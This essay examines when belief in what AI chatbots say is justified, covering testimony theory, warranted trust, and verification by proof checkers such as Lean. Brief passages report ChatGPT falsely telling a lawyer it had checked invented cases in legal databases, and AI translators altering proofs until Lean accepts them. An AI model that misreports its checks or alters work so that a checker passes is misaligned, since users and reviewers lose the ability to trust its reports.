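# Warranted Trust in What AI Systems Say

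## What it means to take an AI system's word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* observes that most of what people know about history, science, politics and one another comes from what others have told them. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for telling someone that something is so in a way that lets them believe it on the teller's word. AI chatbots now answer questions on all of these subjects, and their users often believe the answers without being able to check them. Whether such belief can be justified, and by what, is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. The question matters in practice wherever a wrong answer can hurt someone.

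Suppose a patient who takes tablets for high blood pressure is prescribed a new antibiotic and asks a chatbot whether the two medicines are safe together. The chatbot says they are. The patient has no training in pharmacology and could not tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one.

Such cases are common. In *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the American health policy organisation KFF, 32% of US adults said they had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. Most of them wanted quick advice, but some, particularly the young, did so partly because they had trouble affording or getting health care. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the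 information helpful. That is poor evidence that the information is accurate, because a patient who cannot judge an answer will find a wrong one helpful too, at least for a while.

### Examining the answer or trusting the source

The patient could justify believing the chatbot in two ways. One is verification, which means checking whether a particular statement is true by examining the statement itself, its evidence or its proof. The other is to have good reason to trust the chatbot, and to believe the statement because the chatbot made it.

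Full verification would require learning how the body handles each drug and reading the studies of people who took both, which hardly any patient will do. A more realistic option is an interaction checker, a program that looks up pairs of drugs in a curated database. UpToDate, a reference service for clinicians, has one that sorts interactions into categories from "no action needed" through "monitor therapy" and "consider therapy modification" to "avoid combination".

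But a checker is another source. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) ran the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients through both UpToDate's checker and the September 2025 version of ChatGPT-5. They told the chatbot to report only major or contraindicated interactions. It produced 726 alerts, and for 349 of them UpToDate listed no interaction. The model is more than a year old and the patients were very sick, so the results don't show how a current system would handle two common tablets. Ceylan and colleagues used UpToDate as a comparator, not a definitive standard, so even they could not settle every disagreement by pointing to the checker. A patient who gets conflicting answers from the two still has to decide which source to believe.

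### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Everyday speech blurs the difference between reliance and trust. To rely on a source is to act or form beliefs based on its output, whatever one's attitude to the source, as people do with alarm clocks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, people who trust someone also accept being vulnerable to that person, and count on the person to be both competent and willing to do the thing in question. For the philosopher Annette Baier, the difference is that misplaced trust ends in betrayal rather than just disappointment.

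Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, put this as a formula, reliance plus an "extra factor", where the extra factor is usually something like responsibility, commitment or goodwill. Philosophers disagree over whether an AI system could supply it. The reliance half is easier to carry over. Whatever else the patient needs, the patient needs a system that is good at drug interactions. (And at drug interactions specifically. One can trust a physician with a prescription and not with a car.)

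Trust is an attitude a person takes toward a source, while trustworthiness is a property of the source, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, because they did not know she was unqualified. People make the opposite error when prejudice leads them to disbelieve a speaker who deserves belief.

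The Alemi case also shows that "warranted" is ambiguous. It can mean that the person has good evidence for their trust, or that the target of the trust is trustworthy. A patient who had seen a convincing certificate on Alemi's wall would have had some evidence for trusting a psychiatrist who was in fact untrustworthy.

### Trust that trustworthiness causes

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) gives a third sense, stricter than either. It starts from a contract, its term for the particular behaviour that a user counts on. A system M is trustworthy to a contract C if M can maintain C. A person H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to what M does, so there is no trust without perceived risk. H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it.

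The causal clause separates warranted from unwarranted trust, and Jacovi and colleagues explain it by intervention. Suppose someone could make the system better or worse at its task and leave everything else alone. A person's trust is warranted if it would change as a result, and unwarranted otherwise. They turn this into an experimental protocol in which researchers measure people's trust, handicap or improve the model, then measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

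Their example of trust that is right only by luck involves a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking products, so appearance and performance go together, though one doesn't cause the other. Two patients might use the same excellent chatbot. The first believes it because the app looks good and its tone is calm. The second believes it because a hospital pharmacy tests it every month on drug-interaction questions and publishes the scores. Both get a correct answer, but the first patient's trust is unwarranted even though the system deserves it. If the company then swaps in a cheaper, worse model behind the same screen, the second patient's trust will drop when the next scores come out, while the first patient will go on believing the chatbot.

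The definition requires only that a change in the system could in theory change the trust, and does not specify how quickly or how strongly. If the pharmacy tested the system once and never again, the second patient's trust would have come from the system's quality at that time and would not reflect any later decline. A working standard of warrant must also require that trust continue to respond to changes in the system's quality.

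A single statement from a reliable speaker can also be true by luck. In a case by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Wilma knows from long acquaintance that Fred is a highly reliable speaker. Fred tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. This one time, Fred is making it up, but by coincidence it is true. Wilma's trust in Fred is as well supported as ever, yet she does not seem to know where Barney was. Similarly, if a chatbot with an excellent record fabricated its answer about the antibiotic and happened to be right, the patient would have good reason to trust it but would not seem to know the answer.

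Jacovi and colleagues identify two causes of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust arises when a user understands a system's actual reasoning and finds that it matches good reasoning for the task; they compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust rests on behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. When a task requires complex expert knowledge, a layperson cannot gain intrinsic trust, however simple the system's workings are, because they don't know what good reasoning would be. A patient is in this position and can have only extrinsic trust, which is in effect trust in whoever did the testing and in how well the test questions match the ones patients ask.

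### The dispute over human testimony

Philosophers were arguing about when to believe a speaker long before there were chatbots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes taking a speaker's word as treating the speaker as an authority, someone the hearer supposes is better placed to settle the matter. Philosophers disagree about whether the hearer needs a reason to suppose this. It seems that the hearer does, since speakers can lie and make mistakes.

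Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only with positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeaters. A defeater is a reason to doubt a statement or its source that cancels the justification for believing it. The position goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century, and Elizabeth Fricker is among its modern defenders. Reductionism is named for its claim that justification by testimony reduces to more basic sources. The hearer perceives that someone said something, remembers how such reports turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true.

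Reductionists disagree about what the reasons must support. Global reductionists want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Few people could collect them, since that would take first-hand confirmation of a great many facts of history, medicine and biology, and critics add that the attempt is circular. Fricker objected that testimony in general is too broad a category to assess, because people are very reliable about their own taste in music and much less so about politics. The objection applies at least as strongly to AI systems, since a chatbot's record on capital cities is weak evidence that its answer about an antibiotic is correct.

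Local reductionists ask instead for reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. This demand is more sensible but can still be too high. A traveller in an unfamiliar country who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems justified in believing the reply, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Small children believe their parents without checking their record. Some local reductionists answer that the traveller can draw on the context, and Fricker exempts children who are still developing.

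Non-reductionists, including Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid and more recently C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, do not require positive reasons for believing testimony. They hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people say until a defeater turns up. In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner explains that on this view a hearer can accept testimony without judging it to be a good instance of testimony, as long as they do not judge it to be a bad one.

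The standard objection to non-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. Fricker's example is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a notebook, dropped by aliens and written in what looks like English, containing a report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the blogger or the notebook, so non-reductionism seems to permit believing both, which looks irrational.

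Non-reductionists reply that the presumption always left room for doubt. Reid thought that human beings have a natural disposition to tell the truth, a matching disposition to believe, and some sense of when a speaker deserves no trust. Some later defenders make that last part a condition, so that a hearer has the right to believe only while staying alert to defeaters. The reply is reasonable for conversation between people who have experience in common and can read each other a little. It is weaker for the patient, who may stay alert and still see nothing wrong, because a false sentence about an antibiotic can be as fluent as a true one. Reid's reasoning also rests on a claim about human nature, and we cannot assume that the claim applies to software.

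Lackey's own view lies between the camps. The hearer needs enough positive reasons to make belief not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. Like the account in Jacovi and colleagues, this view makes part of the justification depend on what the source is really like, which the hearer may be unable to see.

### Why people depend on others' word

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that telling a careful person to believe less and check more is bad advice. He starts with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer. A person could in principle get the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them. Someone who insisted on trying would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than the experts'.

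Hardwig's main example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 more person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. This work yielded 47 events of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. If people may believe only what they have verified themselves, then nobody was entitled to believe the result, including the people who produced it.

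Hardwig proposes that a layperson, B, can rationally believe a proposition by having good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons concern whether A has done the necessary inquiry, and they may be quite good even if B could not follow A's evidence at all. Hardwig concludes that a patient faced with conflicting medical opinions should not make a diagnosis alone, even after reading a little about the condition.

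Relying on an expert works only if the expert is both competent and honest, and a layperson is badly placed to assess either. Good questions will expose the more obvious quacks. The layperson can also ask other experts about the first one, but then has to rely on them too. Honesty matters more here than it does between equals. Physicists can test a biased colleague's arguments and detect the bias, but a layperson has to accept or reject the expert's word as it stands. A reason to suspect that the expert is lying, has a financial interest or is covering for colleagues can therefore be enough to justify rejecting it.

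Hardwig adds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. In the medicine case, those people are the pharmacologists and clinicians who studied the drugs, and the patient needs reasons to think that the chatbot's answer accurately reflects what they found. The concept of competence applies fairly easily to chatbots, since people can test how often they are right. Honesty is harder to apply, because it is not clear that a chatbot can be honest or dishonest at all.

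There are four responses to this difficulty. Some philosophers hold that AI systems cannot testify, so nobody can literally take a chatbot's word for anything. Others think people should check AI statements one by one and believe those that pass. A more permissive view allows belief without such checks when there are signs that the source is reliable, such as a test record or expert review. The institutional view is that audits, standards, sanctions and correction procedures must first make AI systems worth believing, because individual users cannot tell on their own whether a system is reliable.

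## Whether an AI system can testify

Philosophers of testimony have mostly held that only persons can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this view to three assumptions. A testifier must intend to tell the hearer something, must be subject to norms of rationality and responsibility, and must be something that people can trust rather than merely rely on. Freiman grants that AI systems meet none of these conditions. If AI systems therefore cannot testify, a patient who believes what a chatbot says about an antibiotic is not relying on testimony, and the belief needs some other justification.

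### Assertion and responsibility

The most developed argument that AI systems cannot testify rests on responsibility. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) starts from the claim, accepted by most writers on AI ethics, that machines are not moral agents. When a machine does harm, then, either a human is responsible or nobody is. Philosophers call this problem the "responsibility gap". Sparrow and Flenady use the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory of assertion to argue that anyone who accepts this gap must also accept a gap in testimony.

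Brandom holds that making a claim means publicly taking on commitments. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper ought to agree that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. Anyone who doubts the claim may ask for reasons, and the speaker should give them. The speaker is also committed to acting on the claim. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child doesn't grasp what the sentence commits a speaker to, and so cannot really mean it. Adults who make bad claims can expect criticism, exclusion from later discussions or, in professional life, punishment for malpractice.

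Sparrow and Flenady's argument then runs like this:

1. To assert something is to perform an action for which the speaker answers to others.
2. Only something that others can hold responsible can perform such an action.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it produces.
4. A machine therefore cannot assert anything, and so cannot testify.
5. Taken by itself, then, a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything.

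The conclusion sounds more drastic than it is. Brandom has an example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" when it sees something red, which it does reliably. He allows a listener to infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because squawks and red things go together, much as a photocell's signal goes with light of a certain frequency. But the listener cannot take over the parrot's claim as a premise, since the parrot has made none. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks. A person may watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track something in the world, and form beliefs on that basis, but the responsibility for doing so is that person's own. (They also write that without a human being to vouch for them the outputs are "evidentially worthless". That is hard to square with the parrot, unless the person who watched the machine counts as the one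 who vouches.)

For the listener, the difference between a parrot and a person is rather small. A listener who infers from a parrot's words that something red is nearby can also conclude that it is coloured and isn't green, just as if a person had spoken. But the speaker does affect who has to defend the belief. Someone who repeats a pharmacist's statement can refer a challenger back to the pharmacist. "The machine said so" is at best an excuse, so someone who repeats a chatbot's statement has to give reasons for thinking the chatbot reliable.

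Premise 3 has wide support, although Sparrow and Flenady's defence of it is unusual. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that talk of responsibility makes sense only where talk of remorse and punishment does, and that we tell remorse from mere irritation by a person's face and voice. It is unclear what it would mean for something that looks like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They admit this is controversial and say any other reason for denying machines moral agency would support the premise just as well.

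Premise 2 is more open to challenge. A five-year-old is not a full moral agent, yet adults believe a five-year-old who reports that a neighbour came to the door. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that the child is already partly responsible, since parents scold children for fibbing and expect them to learn from it. But then responsibility comes in degrees, and the argument needs to show that AI systems have none of the kind that assertion requires. Sparrow and Flenady remark that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but could not stop at a red light. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the inability to act on one's words does not rule out AI systems in general. Their other point, that nobody could hold ChatGPT responsible for failing to stop, is much harder to answer.

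### Vouching for what one says

Responsibility has an even larger role in the assurance view of testimony, which Richard Moran and others defend. On this view, a speaker who tells someone something vouches for its truth, and the hearer's reason to believe it is that guarantee, not just the evidence the speaker's words provide. If this view is right, a chatbot's answer lacks what makes testimony worth having, because there is nobody to give the guarantee.

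In the forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), TsviBT makes a similar case about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. TsviBT wants people who assert things in public to stake some reputation on them, so that others can track who is reliable about what, and to be open to cross-examination. For example, if Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls Alice a cheat, it matters whether both got it from Eve, and listeners can only find out by asking. TsviBT thinks LLM text offers none of this, because it doesn't come from a thinker who will keep investigating and correct the record later.

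TsviBT mainly criticizes people who publish LLM text as if they had written it. The argument against them is strong, and it would hold even if LLMs had minds, since the text would still not be the publisher's own testimony. The argument is weaker against a patient who knowingly asks a chatbot. The patient can ask the chatbot follow-up questions, which nobody can do with a leaflet, and people do keep track of how well different chatbots perform.

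In *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023), a talk at Oxford, Elizabeth Fricker, the reductionist discussed in the previous section, counted the output of Siri, Alexa, satellite navigation and ChatGPT as fake testimony. Such output has the effect its human creators intended by mimicking an intentional act of communication, but no such act takes place. A speaking machine is therefore a different kind of thing from a speaker, though Fricker treated it as a further question whether people need a different kind of justification for believing it.

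The assurance view has trouble explaining why a guarantee should make a statement more likely to be true. Suppose a pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, and a stranger with the same prescriptions overhears. The pharmacist has vouched only to the customer, but the stranger seems to have just as good a reason to believe the statement. A sincere guarantee from an incompetent pharmacist would give neither of them much reason to believe it. Jennifer Lackey has raised an objection of this kind. Vouching does seem to matter as evidence, since people take more care over statements they will have to answer for. An AI system's output lacks that evidence, so something else has to make up for it.

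### Learning from words

Lackey also gives the best reply to the idea that testimony must express a mental state. In one of Lackey's cases, a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution because the evidence supports it. The pupils learn that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although their teacher does not believe it.

In a stranger case, brain damage makes a woman called Bertha consistently misidentify wild animals, and she also consistently lies about what she has seen. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but, meaning to deceive, says it is a deer. Her statements about the animals she sees are nearly always true even though her beliefs about them are nearly always false, so someone who listens to her can learn what is in the woods. Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker's words rather than the speaker's beliefs, so only the statement has to be reliable.

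Lackey does not extend this view to chatbots, though it seems to suit them. On her definition, a speaker testifies that *p* through an act of communication if the speaker reasonably intends its content to convey that *p*, or if others can reasonably take it to do so. The second condition covers Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death and which she had not directly intended for readers. A chatbot's answer might seem to qualify in the same way, but Lackey holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires, goals and motives. Still, if Bertha's listeners can gain knowledge when she has no true belief behind her words, a chatbot's lack of beliefs cannot be what prevents the patient from gaining knowledge. Bertha does have intentions, though, so her case doesn't show that people can gain knowledge from a source that has none.

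Christopher Green went further, arguing in the 2000s that machines can testify. He reasoned that the resulting beliefs have the same content and epistemic status as beliefs from human speech, that hearers form them with the same cognitive ability, and that the experience is the same. Freiman's *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2023) rejects this view because it would credit machines with intentions, responsibility and fitness for trust. That follows only if testimony requires those things, which a defender of Green's view need not accept.

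Freiman also considers whether a chatbot's answer might be the group testimony of everyone whose writing is in its training data. This would help the patient, since some of those people were pharmacologists. Freiman objects that they never intended to tell the patient anything, and that treating them as the speakers would divert attention from the engineers and companies responsible for the product.

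### New concepts and borrowed ones

Freiman's own solution is to leave the concept of testimony alone and add another. A thermometer is a non-human source that gives readings, while a human testifier gives statements in language. A chatbot is a non-human source that gives statements in language, and Freiman called what people get from it "technology-based belief". The paper of 2024 develops this into "AI-testimony", with three conditions:

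- The output states a proposition, or the hearer can infer one from it.
- An AI system generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human being directly involved. This excludes a defibrillator's recorded instructions, and also a text message from one's brother that a phone reads aloud.
- Receiving the output feels to the hearer much like receiving testimony from a person. This is a matter of degree, and a humanoid robot would satisfy it better than a text chat.

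These conditions describe a real phenomenon, but they don't require the source to be reliable. Under Freiman's full definition, a person obtains knowledge that *p* by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and *p* is true. Read literally, this makes any true answer a source of knowledge, even one the chatbot fabricated and got right by chance. Goldberg's case of Fred, who made up Barney's whereabouts and happened to be right, shows why this is too broad. The definition needs a further condition about the quality of the source, and most of the dispute about warranted trust is over what that condition should be.

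In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) makes the related complaint that naming a category is not enough to establish when to believe what falls under it. The category may also have the wrong boundaries. Bell imagines a student who uses LLMs to generate several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands one in. The professor detects the fraud but still learns something about Soviet media. This looks like a case worth studying, yet Freiman's definition may exclude it because a human selected the text.

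Bell proposes to treat AI systems as testifiers only in the way that scientists treat a model as if it were the thing they are studying. The model here is a human testifier. What philosophers know about human testifiers carries over to AI systems under three conditions, which Bell adapts from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. Human testifiers and AI systems must share observable features, those features must produce or explain the property of interest in humans, and there must be no known difference that would break this connection in AI systems.

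A layperson choosing between two human experts who disagree would look at their track records, their possible biases and what other experts think. Track records can also help in choosing between two chatbots that disagree, because they are a guide to which source is right whether or not it has intentions. Questions about sincerity or resentment do not apply to chatbots, because AI systems have nothing that corresponds to either. Bell accepts that questions about how training affects a system's reliability need an answer from outside the model.

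One of Bell's own comparisons looks doubtful by this standard. Bell likens an expert's assertion to an output that an AI system marks as highly confident. A pharmacist who speaks confidently risks their reputation and perhaps their licence if they are wrong, which is partly why their confidence is informative. A chatbot runs no such risk. Its stated confidence may still be a good guide, but only if testing has shown that its confident answers tend to be true.

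### The comparison with experts

Many arguments for relying on AI systems compare them with human experts. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes the argument that because a layperson can rightly defer to a cardiologist without following the cardiologist's reasoning, nobody should object to an AI system merely because its workings are opaque. Boisseau argues that experts and AI systems are both opaque to some degree, but that this does not make both of them "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from non-experts.

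Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They find Boisseau's objections to the first claim unsuccessful, and add that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. By contrast, the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that belief in the reliability of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, can't be reduced to belief in instruments or to belief in experts.

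Distinguishing expertise from authority removes some of the disagreement. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise because expertise requires a connection with understanding. Majszak and Sartori could agree and still say that a patient should sometimes accept what an AI system produces. But the distinction does not fix the argument from opacity, as Amber Ross's version shows. Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert, so that people may defer to an opaque AI system only if neither humans nor transparent models have done the task at the required scale, transparent models could not practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque system in the time available. Bell, who discusses Ross's version at length, notes that these conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. They are not sufficient, because they require only that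 people have no better way of getting an answer themselves, and a useless system could meet all three.

Other cardiologists can follow the cardiologist's reasoning and object to it, but with some AI systems, Hardwig's chain of appeals to authority may never reach anyone who has the evidence. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* raises this problem for research. On a widespread view, scientists can depend on work they don't understand because they trust the colleagues who do, and such trust is possible only between agents who can be held to account. When researchers depend on an AI system that is opaque to everyone, no colleague understands its work, and the system itself is not an agent.

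*Of Opaque Oracles* answers with the example of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trust of this kind. The example is favourable because biologists can compare predicted structures with ones that laboratories have measured. It still shows that the chain can end with people who have good evidence that such results are usually right, even if they don't understand how the system reached them.

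### Betrayal, blame and belief

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two medicines are safe to take together, and the combination puts the patient in hospital. Whether the patient is entitled to feel betrayed by the chatbot depends on what the chatbot is. Most philosophers who follow Baier in tying trust to betrayal think that only people can betray. On that view, anger at the software would be like anger at a collapsed bridge. The patient may still be entitled to feel betrayed by the company, for example if it promoted the chatbot for medical questions while knowing that the chatbot answered them badly.

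When a medical chatbot gives a patient false information, who is responsible depends less than one might expect on whether its answer counts as testimony. Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way someone used the program, not the computer. With a chatbot, many parties could be responsible, including the company that trained the model, the firm that built the medical app and perhaps a clinic that recommended it. Freiman calls this the problem of "many hands", a term borrowed from Helen Nissenbaum. Sparrow and Flenady warn against solving it by blaming someone who never vouched for the answer and had no means of checking it. Classifying the answer as testimony would not help the patient, since the chatbot cannot pay compensation or lose a licence.

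The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest about whether the patient's belief could have been justified. In a 2015 paper, Fricker discussed recorded train announcements, which she also counts as fake testimony. A passenger who discovers that an automated system produces the announcements still has as good a basis for believing them as before. Brandom allows the inference from the parrot, and Sparrow and Flenady allow belief in a machine that someone suitable has found reliable. None of them denies that people can learn from what a machine produces.

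Non-reductionists hold that people have a presumptive right to believe what they are told, which is the easiest route to justification. Reid based that right on human nature, and the assurance view bases the hearer's reason to believe on the speaker's guarantee. If AI systems do not testify, neither basis is available, so the patient loses this route and needs positive reasons to believe the chatbot. Reductionists require such reasons for human speakers too, so on their view the patient's task is much the same whether or not the chatbot testifies.

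The view that people should check AI statements one by one does not depend on whether AI systems can testify, since verification examines a statement whatever its source. Nor does the view that people may believe AI systems on signs of reliability, provided it treats those signs as evidence about a source and not as grounds for interpersonal trust. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, can judge beliefs based on a chatbot's output the same way they judge beliefs based on a thermometer's reading.

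Sparrow and Flenady even lend the institutional view some support. They think machine outputs can justify people's beliefs once human beings take responsibility for those outputs. Audits and sanctions are one way to enforce that responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady do not require whoever vouches for a system to explain how it works. It may be enough that someone whose peers regard them as a sound judge has watched the system perform reliably over time. The community that accepts this person's word can later withdraw its acceptance, as judges revise earlier decisions at common law, so Sparrow and Flenady say that people can plaster over the testimony gap but never close it.

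## The case for checking AI statements

A patient who needs positive reasons to believe a chatbot could look for them in the chatbot's record or in the answer itself. On the most cautious view, people should believe an AI system's statement only to the extent that someone has examined the statement or the grounds for it, whatever the system's record. Defenders of this view have to show that judging the source isn't enough and that checking statements can replace it.

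### Judging a chatbot like any other source

Much of the argument against trusting chatbots comes from Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* (2025). Magnus believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, and asks whether he could trust a chatbot even that much. People have several ways of deciding whether to believe what they read online, and he thinks chatbots undermine five of them.

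People accept claims from established authorities. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be such an authority, because it has a model of what people write but not of the world they write about. A chatbot that has learned from chess games and commentary may play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. On this account, chatbots produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech without concern for whether it is true.

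Readers also use style to judge whether to trust a text. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a language model can learn the style without the physics. Checking whether an answer is plausible only helps a reader reject absurd ones. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and a reader can tell from the name that this is wrong. To accept a plausible answer, a reader needs to know that the source is asserting it and not guessing, and Magnus thinks readers can't tell this from a chatbot's output.

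A more careful reader might test the source on things they already know. (Magnus calls this calibration, though the word more often means how well stated confidence matches the share of statements that turn out true.) This test works with people because a source's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. But ChatGPT gave Magnus a pretty good account of the argument from inductive risk, which philosophers discuss a lot, and a terrible account of the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of papers use.

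Finally, a reader can ask several sources and believe what they agree on, but asking several chatbots, or the same one repeatedly, adds little. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

Magnus allows that there may be other strategies for trusting a chatbot. But he thinks using chatbots only for rough drafts does little to avoid the problem, because whoever edits the draft must either believe each claim or check it.

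He drew his examples from ChatGPT as it was in 2023, and two of his premises no longer hold. Chatbots can now retrieve documents and cite them, so the lawyer's question could lead to a real search. Developers also no longer rely only on human writing and human feedback to train models. They now reward answers that pass an objective test, such as matching the known solution to a mathematics problem. One such system, Anthropic's Claude Fable, helped to refute a famous conjecture in July 2026, and it is hard to maintain that a system that can do this has only a model of how mathematicians talk.

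Magnus's points about style and uneven knowledge have held up better. A couple of days after that refutation, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample was found. Claude's training data presumably ended too early to include the counterexample, and it replied, as fluently as if it were correct, that the premise was wrong and that nobody had found one.

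If an AI system is so hard to judge as a source, the alternative is to check what it produces. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank the checks on AI systems that do research by strength. Formal proof verifiers come first, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with human judgment and then a model's own opinion near the bottom. They argue that an AI system's discoveries deserve trust when a verifier outside the model decides what counts. Such checking is often difficult. Of the 24 systems they examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

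### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they sound. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result, the same problem Hardwig's physicists had.

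The method works even on output too long for any person to read. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents had written 13 million lines of code in eleven days, The Next Web reported in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool over it, so he did not have to read it all or take Anthropic's word.

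The checker can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. A later version fixes the bug, but the episode shows that a person who relies on Lean is still relying on its software to work correctly.

Defenders can reply that a kernel has one narrow job, so it is far easier to test than a general-purpose chatbot. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, also points out in *Lean: Machine-Checked Proofs as Infrastructure for AI and Science* (2026) that other programs can check an exported proof independently. A bug in one of these programs is unlikely to be in all of them.

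A harder problem is that the checker verifies the statement in the code, which may not be the statement people have in mind. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The coded version required only that the sum of two primes minus the target even number be zero, in arithmetic that counts negative results as zero. The primes 3 and 3 therefore pass for every even target from 6 upwards. With a target of 20, for example, 6 − 20 counts as zero. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, but when Karazoupis then tested 999,998 targets with exact arithmetic, 3 and 3 added up to only one of them.

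Mismatches also arise when nobody means to mislead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes the post's count for the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 papers with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code stated these papers' main theorems, so a reader who assumed it did would be responsible for the mistake.

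Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the code passes, so passing code does not show that the written proof is correct. They find that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not match the written version. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

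Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can accept all of this, because they need only the final statement to be right, not the written proof. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of Anthropic's code with the papers behind it. Some intermediate results differed from the published ones, but none of the differences established an error in the code or the papers. The final statement takes a few lines and mentions only natural numbers, addition and powers, so a reader with school algebra and a little help with the notation can understand it. This reply is weaker for theorems that depend on many specialised definitions, because the reader has to check those too.

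### Counterexamples

A single case can settle some claims without a proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. The first map would then never send two different points to the same place.

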